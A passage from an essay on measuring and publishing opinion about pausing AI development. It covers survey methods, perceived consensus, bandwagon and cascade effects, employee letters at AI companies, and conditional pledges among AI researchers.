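Campaigners could do this deliberately. If a quarter of respondents support a pause but predict only 10% support, while everyone else still predicts 75%, the average prediction falls to about 59%. Actual support, at 60%, is now higher than predicted, so "pause" becomes the surprisingly popular answer. Prelec and colleagues recommend the Bayesian truth serum to discourage such lies, but it has the weaknesses Lehmann describes.

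Polls with more than two options also take more work to answer. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the rule to rankings. A direct version would need a prediction for every possible order, and the number of orders grows from six for three policies to 720 for six. The paper therefore develops a way to combine partial votes and predictions.

The rule is more useful for the factual beliefs behind a policy. A pollster could ask, "Given current evidence, could inspectors find every AI data centre above a certain size in China within a year?" A few specialists in satellite imagery or electricity grids may have good reasons for an answer that most respondents would reject, and may know they are in the minority. If 30% answer "yes" when people expected 15%, the pollster shouldn't announce that inspections would work, but she should ask those who said yes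 how inspectors would find the data centres.

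## How published results change what people think others believe

When a newspaper reports that two-thirds of the public wants to pause AI, its readers learn about other people's views, and some may act differently. People's beliefs about what others think, called perceived consensus, can be badly wrong. Suppose 65% of adults support a moratorium but most people guess that only 40% do. Psychologists call this kind of shared mistake pluralistic ignorance. An accurate poll could correct it, and a senator who had kept quiet about her support might then introduce a bill.

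Suppose that only 45% support a moratorium, but a campaign gets 65% by asking a leading question. Some readers may start to support a moratorium because most people seem to, and the campaign will then have created part of the majority it reported. Support could also rise after an accurate poll if people had underestimated it, so a rise alone wouldn't show whether the published figure had corrected a mistaken belief about public opinion or caused one.

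### Why people move towards a majority

A bandwagon effect occurs when people join the larger side just because it is larger. They may like being with the winners or think the matter is settled. Their preferences have really changed, although they have learned nothing about AI. Other people sympathise with the underdog and move the opposite way, so a poll can change many minds while barely changing the overall result.

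A reader might also treat the majority as evidence. If 70% of people favour a pause, she may think they probably know something she doesn't. That is reasonable if they made up their minds separately, but not if they copied one another. Suppose 101 people take turns saying in public whether a halt would make a catastrophe less likely, and each has private evidence with a 60% chance of pointing to the right answer. If the first two agree, the third should go along with them even if her own evidence points the other way, because she is outnumbered two to one. Everyone after her faces the same choice, so the group never learns what evidence the rest have. If the first two disagree, the process starts again with the third. The group will settle on the wrong answer about 31% of the time, compared with about 2% in a private vote.

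People can also change what they say without changing what they think. In 1974, the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described one way this happens in her theory of the spiral of silence. She argued that people fear isolation, so they keep track of which opinions are gaining ground and say less when they feel outnumbered. Their silence makes their view look rarer than it is, which silences more of the people who share it.

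The economist Timur Kuran studied people who go further and publicly support what they privately oppose. He called this preference falsification, and argued in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) that it can make public opinion look stable until it suddenly collapses. In an example adapted from his, ten researchers at an AI company privately want a halt. One will say so whatever the others do, two will speak once two colleagues have, and six more need three, four, five, six, seven and eight colleagues respectively. The last will never speak. So one researcher speaks out and nobody joins her. But if one of the two who were waiting for two colleagues decides that one is enough, he speaks, then the other does, and the rest follow until nine of the ten have called for a halt, even though none of them wants it more than before.

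An anonymous poll can find opinions that people are hiding, and publishing the results might start a chain like this one. Anonymity does not remove bandwagon effects, because people who have changed their opinion to match a popular one will give the new opinion even in a secret ballot.

### How large the effects are

Experiments on voting suggest that bandwagon effects are real but fairly small. In 2021 Mike Farjam reported an online experiment in which people voted on real political organisations. Options that led in an earlier poll won about 7% more votes when participants saw the poll. Rebecca Morton and colleagues (2015) studied French overseas territories where, until a reform in 2005, people voted after exit polls had revealed the result in mainland France. They estimated that knowing the result cut turnout by about 11 percentage points and made those who still voted more likely to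 choose the expected winner.

The spiral of silence also looks weak on average. Jörg Matthes and colleagues combined 66 studies in 2018 and found a correlation of about 0.10 between how much support people thought their opinion had and how willing they were to express it. But few people in such studies risk their jobs by speaking, so the effect may be much stronger inside an AI company.

In the 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues mentioned earlier, 144 students in Zurich earned money for accurate answers to factual questions, such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy. They answered each question five times, and between rounds they saw either nothing, the average answer in their group of 12, or everyone's answers. Seeing other people's answers made the students' estimates more similar and the students more confident, but it didn't make the group's average more accurate.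 The truth often ended up towards the edge of the narrower range of estimates.

In an experiment by Joshua Becker and colleagues (2017), the group's average answer became more accurate when people saw the answers of only a few others and nobody had special influence, because the least accurate people revised their answers most. But when everyone could see one person's answer, the group moved towards it, whether or not it was right. A headline percentage is more like the second case, because the whole country sees it.

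A false majority may still fade if fair polls follow. Suppose people think support for a pause is 40%, actual support is 50%, and each ten-point rise in perceived support adds one point of actual support. If a poll with a leading question reports 70% support, actual support rises to 53%. A fair poll then reports 53%, perceived support falls, and actual support drops to 51.3%. With further fair polls, it settles at about 51.1%, the same level it would have reached if the first poll had been fair. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that if the public reacts to published figures without sudden jumps, there is always at least one figure a pollster could publish that would turn out to be accurate. Where people have thresholds like those of Kuran's researchers, a small change in perceived support can have a large and lasting effect.

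### Americans' guesses about climate policy

In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 US adults what percentage of Americans supported each of four climate policies and what percentage worried about climate change. They compared the average guesses with surveys the same polling company had carried out that year for a Yale research programme.

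| Opinion | Actual share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a carbon tax, with the money returned to taxpayers | 67% | 37% |
| Supports renewable energy projects on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Supports a requirement for 100% renewable electricity | 66% | 40% |
| Supports the Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |
| Worries about climate change | 66% | 43% |

Between 79% and 88% of respondents guessed too low on each item. Republicans guessed 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats, but the average guess was below half even among Democrats. People in more conservative states and people who followed conservative news tended to be further off.

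Sparkman and colleagues used the same policy descriptions as the Yale surveys, and argue that any leading wording would have raised people's guesses about others' support along with the actual support. This argument holds only if respondents realise how much the wording will sway other people. A description that makes a policy sound free may win over many people who would have expected others to notice the costs. Some of the gap between actual and guessed support could therefore come from inflated support rather than mistaken guesses. Polls on AI risk the same problem.

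Another possible explanation for such gaps is that people are bad at estimating percentages and guess towards the middle. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) reports on surveys by Kevin Tiede and colleagues of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. In one survey, 37% said they would give 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, and the average guess of that share was 34%. Only 4% actually gave, but the average guess was 23%. Across many policies and habits, respondents underestimated how common the common ones were and overestimated the rare ones.

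A pull towards 50% can't fully explain the American results, because the average guess for a policy with 80% support would then still be above 50%, and it was 43%. But a study of AI policy would need to allow for this pull. If people guessed 50% for a pause that has 65% support, they might also guess 40% for a permanent ban that has 30%. A researcher who asked only about the pause would conclude that the public underestimates support for stopping AI.

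Correcting people's guesses has had mixed results. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2020) found that 87% of about 500 married men in Riyadh thought women should be free to work outside the home, but that most of the men underestimated how many others agreed. The researchers told a random half the true figure. Of those men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest. In Tiede's experiments, hearing that 68% were willing to donate made people more willing to say they would, but had no obvious effect on what they gave. Signing up for the job service was free, and perhaps only the fear of disapproval had held the men in Riyadh back. A poll showing wide support for a moratorium might likewise embolden people who fear ridicule without persuading many to give money or time.

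### What people guess about AI

No study seems to have compared support for an AI pause, or for AI regulation more broadly, with what people guess that support to be. The nearest evidence about the public is on a related subject. *Mapping and Increasing Americans’ Actual and Perceived Support* (Law, Gittle and colleagues, 2025) found across eight studies with 6,464 participants that Americans greatly underestimate their peers' support for institutions and policies that protect future generations. People may make the same mistake about AI. But Americans have had decades to take sides on climate, while newspapers have reported majorities for slowing AI since 2023, so some readers may now overestimate support for a halt.

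Among specialists, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) came close to measuring this in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. They surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, asking whether they agreed with various statements and what they thought the alignment community believed. The researchers misjudged one another on several points. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did, and they were more hopeful about progress on alignment than they expected their colleagues to be.

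More than 60% agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development", but the write-up doesn't compare that figure with the researchers' predictions, although the raw data needed to do so are public. The statement also combines two policies. When a forum user pointed this out, Berg agreed that it was unsuitable for measuring support for a full pause, and said it was meant to find out whether researchers thought rapid progress was acceptable. It is also unclear how well the sample represents the field, because the organisers recruited through a post on LessWrong. One commenter who had abandoned the survey suspected that it attracted junior people with time to spare. Berg and his co-authors replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work.

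The same team surveyed about 250 people active in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that respondents expected the movement to rate the promise of causes such as AI risk at 4.43 out of 5 on average, but the actual average was 3.84. In that group, the hidden opinion was that AI risk deserved less priority. Pluralistic ignorance about AI can therefore lead people to overestimate others' concern as well as underestimate it.

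### Claims of hidden support for stopping

In October 2023, Connor Leahy, who ran an AI company called Conjecture and was campaigning for a halt to AGI development, published a post with Gabe on the Effective Altruism Forum. They wrote that people had often told them they were a minority in the AI safety community, but that many of its members privately believed a saner world would already have stopped. They accused these people of lying by hiding that belief and publicly endorsing responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise more safeguards as their models become more dangerous. Leahy and Gabe wrote that these people did so to seem reasonable to politicians and to keep their ties with AI companies.

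Commenters disputed both the accusation and the facts behind it. One pointed out that somebody who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. Another asked whether most people at the organisations held the belief that Leahy and Gabe attributed to them, and worried that campaigners would start to treat genuine disagreement as dishonesty.

Leahy and Gabe had singled out Paul Christiano, a researcher whose work shaped those scaling policies, for "the loudest silence". Christiano published his views the same day, writing that a long, well-enforced global pause could reduce the risk significantly, but that governments were unlikely to adopt one without much clearer evidence of danger. He thought a pause in the West alone would have more ambiguous effects, because AI development might move to places with weaker rules. He also wanted governments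 to adopt safety requirements that would often lead to temporary pauses in practice. Leahy could count him as a hidden supporter of stopping, while Leahy's opponents could argue that he sincerely preferred another policy. The dispute is partly about which question to ask, so a poll that asked about a global pause and a Western one separately might have settled more of it than the accusations did.

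Private remarks aren't always more sincere than public ones. A researcher who meets a passionate campaigner at a party may agree that the world would be better off stopping AI development, because agreeing is easier than arguing. She could be falsifying her preference in that conversation, having stated her real view in her published article.

By 2026 there was more evidence of concern inside the companies. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who told colleagues in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying". The article draws on a dozen employees at several companies. Six of them said some workers were urging executives to pause until proper safeguards existed. Other researchers then spoke under their own names. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic,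 quoted in Common Dreams, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

This looks a little like the chain of researchers in Kuran's example, but most of the public statements were about danger, and people who agree about the danger can still disagree about a halt. A dozen people who talk to a reporter are also unlikely to be typical. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which workers kept safety concerns to themselves because they feared damaging their reputations. That makes hidden concern more plausible, but it doesn't show how many of those workers would support a moratorium.

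*Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, a 2025 LessWrong poll, began with a dispute about what other people believed. It reports that some critics accused rationalists of wanting to speed up AI so that they could live forever, while others accused them of wanting no AGI at all. The votes showed that neither description fitted everybody, but there were too few to show what most rationalists wanted.

### Headlines, sponsors and bets

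Most people who hear about a poll or a letter never read its wording, so the headline largely determines what they think others believe. In July 2026, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. In *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) told CNN's audience that the signatories had urged the government to slow development. thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they had asked only for the means to do so later, and he credits this distinction with attracting people who don't think it is time to slow down.

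Some signatories did want more. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". But his comment doesn't show what the more than 1,100 others wanted. A worried engineer who saw only CNN's headline would conclude that a thousand colleagues agreed with her. She might then speak up and discover that many of them disagreed.

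Researchers can mislead readers in the same way. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes the 2023 letter as signed by "over 33,700 experts", although members of the public could sign it too.

Campaigns also choose which journalists see their polls first. In August 2023, the new AI Policy Institute gave its polling exclusively to Axios. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82% of voters didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI and cited the poll as an example of "slowly eroding trust", though a single poll can't show that trust is eroding. An exclusive also gives one outlet a reason to make the story exciting before anyone else can check it. Critics can mislead too, as ITIF did when it quoted only part of a Blue Rose question, and their readers may think support is weaker than it is.

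A prediction market can add another layer of guesswork. Manifold's *Is slowing down AGI good for AI safety?* let users bet play money on how a majority of Manifold users would answer that question in a poll at the end of 2025. In October 2025, the market put the chance of a majority "yes" at 83%. A careless reader might mistake this for the share of users who thought slowing down was good for safety, or for the chance that it was. If 101 people voted and each had only a 55% chance of saying yes, "yes" would still win about 84% of the time.

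One trader who had bet on "no" wrote that slowing down was probably good for safety, though less obviously than most people thought. That opinion is compatible with the bet, which pays out on how other people answer the poll. But traders could also vote, so anyone who had bet on "yes" had a reason to vote "yes". Voters who saw the market price might also have assumed it reflected the community's opinion. The market's definition of slowing down included investing less in AGI research and declining jobs that advance AI, so even a majority of sincere "yes" votes wouldn't have shown support for a moratorium.

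### Safeguards before and after publication

A pollster can prevent some of these problems by collecting every answer before showing anyone a total. This matters most in forum polls, where later voters can often see how earlier ones voted. In an experiment with more than 100,000 comments on a news site, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen comments a single early upvote. Those comments finished with scores about 25% higher on average. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* started from people's "very different intuitions" about where the alignment community stood. In July 2026, its organisers had 15 researchers answer before opening the polls to everyone else, and said they would compare the two groups in a later report. Holding back the researchers' answers until then stops the community from copying them.

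Each respondent should then predict how a specific group, such as US adults or the other people taking the survey, would answer. She should do this after giving her own answer, as in the AE Studio survey, because thinking about the majority first might sway her. The pollster can then publish actual and perceived support together, and she also needs the predictions to find the surprisingly popular answer. The pollster should include at least one policy she expects to be unpopular, to check whether people are just guessing towards the middle.

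Before the survey starts, the pollster should preregister it by posting the questions, the planned sample and the main comparison in a public registry that records the date. If a campaign registers five polls on a pause and publishes one, readers can ask about the other four. Preregistration also lets critics object to the questions before the pollster has a result to defend, though it can't make a leading question fair.

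The full wording and all the results should appear at the same time as the headline. The British Polling Council gives its members two working days to publish a poll's details, but by then most people who will ever hear of the poll already have. The rule also covers only polls that have been made public, so a campaign can still withhold an unwelcome one.

The pollster should name the sponsor and say who wrote the questions and who saw the results early. She should also include "not sure" answers in the headline figures. Suppose 45% support a pause, 30% oppose it and 25% aren't sure. Leaving out the undecided changes the result to 60% support and 40% opposition, which overstates both sides and gives supporters a majority they don't have.

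A pollster should report what she didn't ask. For a typical poll on a pause, one sentence might be enough: "We did not ask whether respondents would support a pause if China refused to join, or whether they would prefer safety standards." A journalist who reads that is less likely to write that the public wants America to pause alone.

### Conditional pledges

Anonymous polls can reveal hidden support, but a nervous researcher can't learn from them which colleagues would act with her. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) proposes a conditional pledge. A researcher would promise to stop working on more capable AI for a set number of months if enough employees at every leading AI company made the same promise. The companies are provisionally OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Those who joined the stoppage could take leave,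 work only on safety, or walk out.

Employees would sign with their real names and prove where they worked, but the organisers would keep the names secret unless the condition was met. Until then the website would show only a count for each company, under labels such as "Org. A". The plan begins with a survey asking researchers how many colleagues would have to join them and how long a stoppage they would accept.

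This pledge could let researchers in Kuran's example go public without any of them having to be braver. If it takes effect at nine signatures, nine of the ten can safely sign, because each knows that at least eight colleagues will go public with her. If it requires ten, it will never take effect. If it requires five, only five will sign, because the others want more company than that. The organisers need to know roughly what people's thresholds are before choosing the number, which is a strong argument for doing the survey first.

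Requiring enough signatures at every company makes the pledge much harder to trigger. If the threshold is 50 and DeepSeek has 49 signatures, the pledge isn't triggered, however many people sign elsewhere. Chinese researchers might face consequences worse than losing a job. Foreigners on some US work visas would have 60 days to find a new employer if dismissed. According to the proposal, there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address, so a leak could expose the people the secrecy is meant to protect.

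The published counts would be hard to interpret. Signing carries little risk while the threshold looks out of reach, so someone might sign to raise the number and withdraw if it neared the threshold. But many people who want a halt wouldn't risk their visa for it, so a low count would not mean that few researchers want one. It could still convince researchers who want a halt that they are alone. The organisers could avoid this by withholding the counts until the total passed some minimum.

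A milder version would only ask people to sign a statement once enough others had agreed to. Some people seem to want this kind of protection. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, counted 267 anonymous signatures among the 1,134 on the July letter, even though it made a mild request that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed. More people would presumably have wanted to hide their names if the letter had called for a halt.

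### When withholding results also sways opinion

If nobody publishes a poll, people go on guessing what others believe, and the climate research suggests that their guesses can be wrong by 30 points. Delaying publication tends to favour whichever side people already believe is ahead. It also gives an advantage to anyone with private polls. Italy bans the publication of new election polls in the last 15 days before a vote, but the parties can still commission them, so politicians know more about public opinion than voters do. A similar ban during a debate on an AI moratorium would leave the companies and the campaign groups with polls that nobody else could see.

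This is a good argument against suppressing results, but a much weaker one against waiting a week for the last responses. The pollster can set the publication date when she registers the survey and keep the results from everyone, including the sponsor, until then. If she publishes on that date whatever the result, neither side can benefit from the timing.

A pollster can measure how much earlier polls influence respondents, even though she can't make them forget the ones they have read about. Before asking about a pause, she could tell one random group that 67% of Americans favoured one in Verasight's poll, tell another that 38% supported slowing AI in the three-state study, and tell a third nothing. Both figures are genuine, so she wouldn't have to deceive anybody, though she should show everyone both polls and their wordings afterwards. If support were four points higher in the first group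 than in the second, she would know roughly how much published results might affect the next poll.
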